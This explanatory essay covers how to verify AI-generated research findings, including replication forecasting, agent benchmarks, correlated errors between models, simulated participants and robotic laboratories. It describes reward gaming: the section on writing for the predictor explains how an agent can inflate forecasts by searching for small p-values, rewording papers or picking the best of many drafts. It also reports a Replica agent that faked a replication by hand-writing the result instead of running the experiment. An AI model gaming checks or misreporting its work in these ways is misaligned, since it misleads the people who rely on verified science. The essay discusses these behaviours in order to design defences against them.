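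Models' predictions would be more useful if the models could identify which ones were guesses. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well people and models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Human experts got about 80% right when they thought the outcome was predictable, and about 5% when they thought only an experiment could settle it. The models' accuracy showed no such link to their own judgments of predictability.

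Another approach is to have a language model play the participants in a psychology study. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that simulated participants rarely reproduced effects that had failed to replicate with people, but also missed some of the effects that had replicated. A simulation's failure to reproduce an effect is therefore weak evidence that the effect won't replicate with people. The training data may also have included reports of famous failed replications, in which case the models would do worse on new findings.

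### Writing for the predictor

Once a good forecast brings publication or money, authors have a reason to work on improving the forecast itself. An AI agent can do this faster than any person. If the predictor gives higher scores to findings with small p-values, the agent can search for an analysis that produces one. Some predictors learn from the wording of papers, and an agent can reword a paper in seconds without changing the data.

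The agent can get a higher forecast for a false finding without understanding how the predictor works. Suppose different drafts of the same false finding get an average forecast of 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the agent writes 20 drafts and submits the one with the highest forecast, that forecast will be about 59% on average. A developer who uses the forecast as a training reward could produce the same effect without anyone intending to cheat, because the agent would learn whatever raises the forecast.

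The Brier score doesn't prevent this gaming, because it gives forecasters a reason to be honest and the finding's author doesn't make the forecast. Keeping the predictor secret helps for a while, although a developer can train against a similar one. The recipient can make gaming harder by scoring the evidence package instead of the prose, and by counting the drafts and analyses in the log. The predictor also needs regular testing against new replications, including replications of some findings it rated highly.

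### A working order

The recipient should start with quick checks on every finding: rerunning the code, screening for impossible numbers, reading the logs and trying other analyses. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) compared language models' reanalyses of 180 published studies with the original findings. They concluded that the models can screen research on a large scale but can't replace expert judgement. A finding that fails these checks badly should go back to its author.

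Passing these checks is not a good reason to skip a replication. The Center for Open Science reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a study that reruns perfectly may be only slightly more likely to replicate.

Next, the recipient lists the decisions that depend on the remaining findings and does the calculation for each one. If a decision has a high ratio, the findings behind it should be replicated before anyone acts on them. If a decision is small and easy to reverse, going ahead and watching what happens may take fewer resources than a replication. Findings that no decision depends on can wait, as long as everyone who sees them knows that nobody has replicated them.

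Some replications should go to findings drawn at random from everything that passed the preliminary checks. If the recipient tests only the findings that look important or doubtful, the failure rate will describe those findings and not the system's overall output. Suppose the recipient reserves five of the 25 annual replications for random draws, and 8 of 20 fail over four years. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 19% to 64%. That range is wide, but if the developer had promised a 5% failure rate, it would show that the system is much less reliable than promised. With 90% power, some true findings fail by chance, so a 40% failure rate would mean that about 34% of the findings were false. The recipient could use that 34% as a starting estimate of the chance that a new finding is false, and correct any forecasts that were consistently too high or too low.

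Random draws also discourage cheating, because the developer can't predict which findings will be tested. If 100 of the 1,000 findings were fabricated, five draws would have a 41% chance of including at least one. Someone other than the developer should make the draw, and only after the system has submitted all its findings.

A draw will sometimes select a finding that would take years or millions of dollars to replicate. Quietly replacing it with an easier one would bias the sample towards affordable findings, as happened in SCORE. The recipient can draw separately from findings that are cheap to replicate and those that are expensive, and should report any they couldn't test as untested.

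## AI agents as replicators

Once the recipient has chosen which findings to replicate, AI agents are obvious candidates to do the work. Whether to rely on them depends on whether they can carry out a replication competently and whether their agreement is independent evidence. Competence doesn't guarantee independence, since an agent can do careful work and still repeat the mistakes of the system it is checking.

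### How well agents can do the work

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to a real replication. It gave AI agents 39 claims that human teams had tested in SCORE, of which 20 had replicated and 19 had not. In three stages, the agent read the paper and searched the web for new data, planned and ran the analysis, and decided whether the result met the criterion for success.

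The best agent, which used GPT-5, agreed with the human team on 30 of the 39 claims (77%). Always answering "replicated" would have scored 51%. With so few claims, the agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%.

These were replications in the sense used here, because the data were new, but people had found or collected the data. The researchers gave the agent the right dataset and the human team's code for the later stages, whatever its own search had found. When they withheld the code, the GPT-5 agent's verdicts matched the human ones less often. For the 19 claims whose new data were on the web, the agent's search found everything it needed in only three cases (16%) and at least one of the sources in 12. This scoring is a little harsh, because it gave no credit for finding a different but equally suitable dataset. The four models tested are no longer the newest, and current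 ones may do much better.

A program can run without errors and still give the wrong answer about whether a claim replicated. In one case, an agent translating a program from R into Python left out the code to load the data, so the program crashed. The agent fixed the crash by loading a file, but it chose the wrong one of two files with similar names. The program then ran and gave the wrong answer.

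Newer models have been tested on a different benchmark, *PaperBenchX* (2026). UniPat AI and advisers at Peking University built it from 93 published papers in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. An agent had to rebuild a key simulation from each paper using the field's specialist software. It could see the values reported in the paper, but copying them earned no credit because the evaluators deleted its saved output and reran its workflow from scratch.

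GPT-6-Astra did best of the ten agents tested, fully reproducing 13 of the 93 tasks (14%), where "fully" means earning more than 90% of the points. On 71 tasks, no agent passed that threshold. Partial success was much more common, and GPT-6-Astra's average score was 59%. It was better at building and running simulations than at showing that the output supported the paper's claim. On one task about connecting light to an optical chip, it got full marks for running the simulation but 42% for validating the result.

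PaperBenchX uses no new real-world data. Rebuilding a simulation can expose a mistake in the original code and fairly test what the equations predict for an antenna, but it does not involve measuring a physical antenna.

The third test, Replica, is mostly about machine learning. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made its 310 tasks by removing results figures from 100 papers. The agent had one hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the missing figure by running its own version of the experiment. Falck and colleagues also trained Faraday, an agent in which a small model directs the work and a much larger one writes the code.

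Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks. It beat both models on 60% of the science papers it had not trained on. The scores came from an AI judge, whose rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts on a set of tasks chosen to be contentious. The experts didn't agree much with one another either.

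The agents in Replica rebuild published experiments, but their work can produce new evidence. A claim about how a model behaves in training is a claim about software, so a fresh training run tests it directly. However, an hour on part of one chip is often far less than the original experiment needed, so a failure at that scale is only weak evidence against the original finding.

Some agents also skipped the experiment. One paper describes a program that improves itself by trying many altered copies. To recreate a figure from that paper, an agent wrote the improved program by hand, without running the search the figure was about. A recipient who looked only at the figure could have mistaken this for a successful replication.

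Every agent did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contain less about those papers, and that newer experiments are harder to scale down. If the first reason is right, scores on famous papers will overstate how well an agent can test a new AI-generated finding.

None of these tests required an agent to recruit volunteers or work at a laboratory bench. For the memory study, an agent could plausibly write the plan, set up the website and analyse the scores, but it would still need a few hundred people to take the course.

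### What a shared flaw does to the evidence

In the earlier belief calculation, a successful replication raised the probability that an idea was true from 78% to 99%, because a false idea had only a 2.5% chance of passing. Suppose the agent shares a flaw with the original system that lets false findings pass half the time. Of the 800 true ideas with a significant original result, 720 pass the replication, as before. But about 112 of the 225 false ones now pass, instead of about six. A success therefore raises the probability only to 86%.

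The table repeats the calculation for other rates of wrong agreement, keeping the agent's chance of passing a true finding at 90%.

| Chance that a false finding passes | Probability it is true after a success | Probability it is true after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 99% | 27% |
| 10% | 97% | 28% |
| 25% | 93% | 32% |
| 50% | 86% | 42% |
| 90% | 78% | 78% |

In the last row, the agent passes false findings as often as true ones, so its verdict gives no information about whether a finding is true. Running the same agent again on the same data doesn't help if it passes the same false findings every time.

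Even with new data, two AI systems might both compare the memory course with a waiting list, leave out the people who stopped attending, and report that the course works.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models made the same errors more often if they shared a company or architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

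A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went to a tempting wrong option.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. By the formula used earlier for AI analysts, three such judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In the same study, leading models from different companies shared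 about as many errors as different versions of Google's Gemini did.

Further evidence suggests that using models from different families is a poor guarantee of independence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than models from different families. Mistakes in the answer key could create this pattern, but removing questions with suspect answers changed little. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), adding a checker from another family didn't reduce shared errors. The largest improvement came from pairing the models that had disagreed most often, though the comparison involved only a few combinations.

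*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, but the causes are less certain. It suggests three: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. To test one possible cause, Hossain and colleagues trained small models on preferences between answers. This slightly reduced the correlation, so that kind of training probably doesn't explain the pattern by itself.

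Two agents may also agree because both were trained on the original paper. Alizadeh and colleagues checked for this in their test of coding agents on social science papers. Given code and data without names, Claude Code identified the title, authors, journal and year of only 11% of the papers. It also did no worse on papers published after its training data ended. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain most of its success, but those tasks came with code to run. An agent that has to judge a famous claim from its own knowledge may be more likely to repeat what was in its training data.

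Shared errors also affect the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the agents in PaperBenchX, including itself, and GPT-5.5 judged Faraday, which uses GPT-5.5 to write its code. Rerunning the code and automatically checking numbers limit this problem, but don't remove it where the judge has to interpret the result.

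Most of these measurements come from short questions with known answers. Agents' errors could be more similar or less similar in a replication that takes days, so a recipient should measure the similarity for the agents they plan to use.

### Setting up an agent to replicate a finding

The recipient should start with a model from a different developer, though this is only a modest safeguard. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted errors in code and documents and compared ways of finding them. One review by the same model in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, which was more than the same model found in two fresh sessions.

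A weaker model can also give a useful second opinion. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, and the three leading models from different companies still gave a more accurate majority vote on their own. Small models are better used to find cases that need a closer look than to decide the verdict.

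The recipient should give the agent the methods but withhold the original result and code, so that it can't copy the result or repeat a bug. The recipient can ask "Does the course change recall, and in which direction?" without revealing that the first study found a gain of 4 points. The recipient should also turn off internet access once the agent has the materials it needs, because the agent could otherwise look up the paper.

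The agent in ReplicatorBench did worse without the code. When the code is withheld, some failed replications will be due to the agent's own mistakes, and a person should check for these before treating the finding as refuted.

The agent then needs new data, preferably from an organisation with no stake in the result. The survey website could recruit and pay the volunteers for the memory study, and send the scores to the agent and the recipient at the same time. That way, the agent can't invent scores or quietly replace them.

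Before any data arrive, the recipient should fix the criterion for success and write it into ordinary code that turns the estimate into a verdict. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code's conclusions could change dramatically while its estimates stayed almost the same. The 73 human teams showed a similar weakness. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions.

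### Testing the replicator with false claims

A recipient can estimate an agent's rate of wrong agreement by mixing claims known to be false in with its ordinary work. If the agent confirms six of 20 such claims, its estimated rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%. By the calculation above, a successful replication by this agent would raise the probability that a finding is true from 78% to between 86% and 96%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 false claims, even if the agent confirms none of them.

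The false claims should contain the kinds of error the recipient fears. Shuffling the group labels in a dataset removes any real effect, but this tests only whether the agent mistakes chance for a finding. A better set would also include duplicated rows, a biased memory test and groups that differed before the treatment began. Published claims that failed to replicate are convenient, but the agent may have read about the failures. The recipient should also include some true claims, because an agent could avoid agreeing with false ones by rejecting everything.

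The scoring also needs care. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave agents fabricated files and let them search the web. It counted an agent as fooled only if its report adopted the false conclusion, not if the report mentioned the conclusion while doubting it.

People should then check a sample of the agent's work, including replications that succeeded without apparent trouble. The agent that loaded the wrong file had a clean log, so a person who investigated only crashes would have missed the error. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents test research claims and look for planted faults. It acknowledges that no human checked the planted faults, or the verdicts from a series of tests that agents ran from start to finish. Its results therefore show how the system performs when AI agents do nearly all the checking, but not whether human experts would have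 reached the same verdicts.

More than one person should check each case where possible. In ReplicatorBench, experienced researchers agreed only moderately when they graded the same parts of an agent's work.

### Simulated participants

Recruiting people is slow, so some researchers have a language model play the participants. They tell it, for example, that it is a 45-year-old teacher from Ohio, show it the survey and record its answer. Thousands of these simulated participants can finish in an afternoon. Their answers are the model's predictions from its training text, which may include the original study. They are not new data for a claim about people, because nobody has observed another person.

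Defenders of the method have good evidence that its predictions are often accurate. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 70 preregistered US survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the model predicted the results at least as well as human forecasters. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 real participants. Many of the studies appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized all the results. Jacy Anthis, a researcher quoted by Stanford University (2025), is optimistic about the method and argues that social scientists need tools that can keep pace with society and technology.

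But predicting which effects will be large is different from testing whether an effect exists. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that simulated 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where the human study had found none. If one simulation had both rates, it would pass false findings about as often as true ones, and a success would leave the 78% in the belief calculation unchanged. This estimate is too pessimistic, because it combines the best rate for real effects with the worst for null ones, and some of the human studies probably missed real effects. Even so, it shows that a high rate of successful replications can be very weak evidence that the findings are true.

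The size of a simulated effect is even less reliable. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, repeated 12 human studies with ten models. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human effect sizes, the scores ranged from about 0 to 0.29. Agreement on whether an effect existed and in which direction was higher, at 0.36 to 0.59. The results also depended on how the researchers described the participants. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore try several descriptions and models to get it. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) addresses this danger.

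A large simulated sample doesn't solve this. With a million simulated volunteers, even a tiny bias in the model will produce a very small p-value. The p-value will also reflect how much the model's answers vary, and they often vary less than people's.

Hullman and colleagues argue that simulated answers can replace human ones only under strict conditions. The model must not have seen the relevant studies in training, and its errors must not distort the comparison the researcher wants to make. Even a highly accurate model can fail the second condition. In one demonstration they cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but its errors were related to the variable under study. The resulting estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher who could show that the errors were harmless would already know so much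 about people's answers that they would hardly need the simulation.

Some researchers prefer to combine simulated answers with a smaller number of real ones, and *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments* also favours using model predictions alongside human data. Suppose a model simulates answers for 10,000 people, with an average of 60 points. The researcher then surveys a random 200 of those people. Their real answers average 56, while their simulated answers average 61. The model therefore overestimates by about 5 points, and the corrected average for all 10,000 is 55. This estimate is more precise than one from the 200 people alone if the model predicts individual answers well, but the simulation adds little if it predicts them badly.

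This could reduce the number of volunteers needed for a survey about attitudes. It would help much less with the memory study, because a language model can't take a four-week course and find out whether its memory has improved.

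## Robotic laboratories as replicators

An AI agent can plan a replication and analyse the results, but it needs new data, which robots can collect in parts of chemistry and biology. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that also chooses and analyses its own experiments within a set field, using each result to decide what to try next.

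### How a robotic experiment runs

A chemist can follow an instruction like "add the acid slowly", but a robot needs a volume, a rate and a container. Chemists have developed programming languages to specify these details. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes how one of them, XDL, let machines carry out published procedures, and how later projects ran protocols on more than one kind of robot.

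Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a complete cycle of design and testing. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed recipes for making a fluorescent protein outside living cells, and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston tested them. Each recipe combined an extract of broken-up bacteria, DNA that encodes the protein, and chemicals such as salts and sugars. The goal was to minimize the cost per gram of protein.

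1. GPT-5 planned a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. It chose 78 recipes, with four wells for each, and the remaining wells held controls and reference samples.
2. Software rejected plans that the robots couldn't carry out and translated the others into instructions for each machine.
3. Dispensers filled the wells, and robotic arms and a track moved the plates between machines.
4. The plates usually spent 20 hours in an incubator. A plate reader then measured how brightly each well glowed, and software converted the brightness into grams of protein per litre.
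5. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next plates.

People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff programmed the robots' workflows, made the bacterial extract, prepared the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also fixed problems the robots couldn't. In the first round, wells with the same recipe often gave very different amounts of protein, with a standard deviation above 40% of the average. Staff tested the solutions by hand and changed those that were hard to dispense accurately, which brought the typical figure down to 17%. A replicator would need to know about those changes as well as the final recipe.

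Moving a robotic laboratory to a different kind of experiment is also slow. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, note that existing systems run only the procedures they were built for and that adapting them takes extensive manual engineering. Their system designs the laboratory layout, the robots' skills and the workflow from a stated goal. They tested it on a real synthesis of quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals.

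### Eve and the breast cancer literature

The most direct test of a robot as a replicator used Eve, a system originally built for early drug discovery. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, used text-mining software to search 12,260 breast cancer papers and extract about 36,000 statements that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity. They narrowed these to 74 statements about genes known to matter in breast cancer and drugs they could easily buy.

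Two teams tested the statements on two breast cancer cell lines, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing for years. Machines added the drug, left the cells for 24 hours and measured the gene's activity. The researchers counted how many repeats showed a rise and how many showed a fall. With six repeats, all six must show the same direction of change for a p-value below 0.05.

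| Result | Statements |
|---|---|
| Tested | 74 |
| Significant change in either direction, in at least one test | 43 |
| Change in the published direction, in the cell line the paper had used | 6 |
| Change in the published direction, in a different cell line | 16 |

Roper and colleagues add the last two rows and report that 22 statements held. One statement appears in both rows, so 21 different statements held, or 28% of those tested.

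This is a poor estimate of how much of the literature is true. If each of the 74 statements had four tests (two teams and two cell lines) and no drug had any effect, chance alone could produce a significant change for up to about 14 of them. Random guesses about the direction of the 43 changes would have matched the papers about 21 times.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. About half of the 43 statements came from experiments on other cells, and cell lines change genetically as laboratories grow them, so even two batches of MCF7 may respond differently. One paper reported that resveratrol, a compound found in grapes, raises the activity of the gene PTEN in MCF7 cells. In Eve's tests, PTEN activity fell in both cell lines. Roper and colleagues think this casts doubt on whether other laboratories would get the published result, but doesn't show that the original laboratory was wrong.

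The work took about 18 months and was only partly automated. Roper and colleagues estimated that a larger automated system could test the remaining statements in five years for about $10 million, or $278 each. That is much less than the $53,000 per paper spent in the cancer biology project, but each statement concerns only one drug and one gene, while the cancer project repeated several experiments from a typical paper.

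King, who worked on the Eve study, still cites it in the 2026 survey as the demonstration that machines can test the literature, and describes a large-scale system as a proposal. Language models can now extract far more from a methods section than the 2022 text-mining software could, but they can't recover details missing from the paper.

### The A-Lab dispute

Even when robots carry out an experiment correctly, software can misread the result. The A-Lab at Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, an algorithm proposes another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) initially reported that the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in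 17 days.

Identifying the product is the hard part. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, software looks for a crystal, or mixture of crystals, whose calculated pattern fits the measured one. Different crystals can have almost identical patterns, so a good fit doesn't prove the software has found the right one.

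Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the A-Lab's results by hand, using data recovered from the published graphs. They found errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 syntheses classed as full successes. In 18, the fit to the data was very poor. In 24, the reported crystal had different metals in a regular order, but there was no evidence of that order, and a material with the same metals placed at random was already known. For example, an ordered compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen should have produced extra peaks that weren't in the data. Five of the materials reported as new were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

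Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab group, replied to early criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt" that a person could do a better refinement, but he added that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), which the journal published in January 2026, explains that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. After reanalysing the X-ray data by hand, the team upheld 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked the reanalysis. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

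These verdicts conflict less than they seem. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful whether the metals are ordered or partly disordered, while Leeman and colleagues mainly asked whether the material was new. The robots could therefore have made most of the intended compounds without discovering anything. The two groups still disagree about some samples, including several where Leeman and colleagues thought a mixture of known materials explained the data better.

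The dispute shows how automation can repeat one mistake many times. The database of predicted materials contained only ordered crystals because the calculations behind it can't represent atoms placed at random. That limitation affected two-thirds of the claimed successes. A second robotic laboratory with the same software could have made the same powders, measured the same patterns and appeared to replicate most of the discoveries. The experiments took 17 days, but the correction came almost 26 months after publication. Even then, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from early 2026, repeated the figure of 41 new compounds.

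The A-Lab now relies more on people for this step. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of 1,351 X-ray scans from the laboratory, software did the first analysis, and experts checked the results and redid the wrong ones. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that this is hard to automate because the usual measure of fit can look good for a wrong answer and bad for a right one, so experts also inspect the pattern by eye. In *AutoXRD* (2026), AI models were fairly good at judging whether to accept a finished refinement, but much weaker at doing one.

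### Speed, cost and funding in 2026

Robotic laboratories can already run experiments on a scale that few human teams could match. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a project with Ginkgo that tested more than 36,000 recipes in six months. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

That 40% compares $422 with $698, a figure Smith and colleagues took from another laboratory's paper. They did not report running the old recipe alongside the new ones. The $422 came from small tubes that people filled by hand. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same recipe made only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. A replicator who used different containers could therefore get a far worse result even if the original claim were true. A better replication would have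 a second laboratory make its own bacterial extract and run both recipes side by side in the same type of tube.

Several companies are investing in this kind of laboratory. The startups Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs want AI agents to control physical experiments. Google DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its AI agents helped produce.

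Governments are also funding automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them, and the US government's Genesis Mission is meant to connect the Department of Energy's experimental facilities with universities and AI companies. The UK has asked for ideas for automated laboratories and already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Google DeepMind acknowledges that automated laboratories are expensive, still at an early stage and suitable only for some fields. Replicators would also have to compete for robot time with scientists who want to test new ideas.

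### What makes a robotic replication independent

A robotic laboratory could repeat the earlier plate-reader experiment, in which a new compound seemed to slow the growth of a bacterium. It could follow the protocol exactly, record every run (ideally with signed instrument records) and fill hundreds of wells, which would largely rule out chance and careless pipetting as explanations. But if it used the original bottle of compound and that bottle was contaminated, the same error would appear in every well.

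Some simple arithmetic shows how little the extra wells can add. Suppose the measured slowdown varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and between wells in one laboratory with a standard deviation of 20. The uncertainty in the average is then:

√(10² / number of laboratories + 20² / total number of wells)

In an invented example, four wells in one laboratory give an uncertainty of about 14 points. Using 400 wells there only reduces it to about 10, because adding wells at one site can never push the uncertainty below the variation between sites. Four laboratories with four wells each reduce it to about 7, using only 16 wells in total.

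The Eve study doesn't meet this standard because its two teams used the same robot in the same laboratory, months apart. Even with this shared setup, both teams found a significant change in the same cell line for only two of the 43 statements. Many tests had few repeats, which may explain much of why the number was so low.

For a robotic replication to count as independent, the recipient should insist on at least three things:

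- **A second site.** Different staff should run the experiment in a different building, preferably on another manufacturer's robots, since two sites with the same control software could share a dispensing bug.
- **Separately sourced materials.** The compound should come from another supplier or a fresh synthesis, and the bacteria from a culture collection. The laboratory should test both to confirm what they are.
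- **A separate analysis.** Someone who hasn't seen the original result should analyse the raw data with different software. A second AI model may simply repeat the first one's mistakes.

Separate materials make a failed replication harder to explain, because the new compound or bacteria may differ from the old ones in a way that affects the result. To check the compound, the second laboratory can also test a sample of the original. If the original slows the bacteria and the new batch doesn't, the next step is to analyze both chemically.

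The replicators should also have the robot place the treated wells at random, in case the original experiment put them all at the edge of the plate.

Standard equipment can help laboratories get the same results. Berkeley Lab attributes many conflicting results to small differences in the environment or in how people handle samples. It describes how researchers replicated plant experiments using EcoFABs, which are standardised devices for growing plants. Matching results from such devices are good evidence that the procedure transfers between laboratories, but they don't show that the plants would behave the same way in a field.

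### Experiments that robots can't repeat

Most empirical research happens outside the small wells that laboratory robots work with. In a clinical trial, robots can process the blood samples, but they can't recruit the patients or shorten the wait for outcomes. In a field study, drones and sensors can count trees or measure rainfall, but nobody can recreate last summer's drought to repeat the study.

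Experiments on animal behaviour are hard to replicate even indoors. Cameras can track mice all day, but mice also react to noise, smells and the people who handle them. In 1999 John Crabbe and colleagues ran the same behavioural tests on the same strains of mice in three laboratories, matching the equipment, procedures and animal care as closely as they could. Some results still differed consistently between laboratories. A robot could make the handling more uniform, but it would have to measure many conditions in each building before anyone could explain why the mice there behaved differently.
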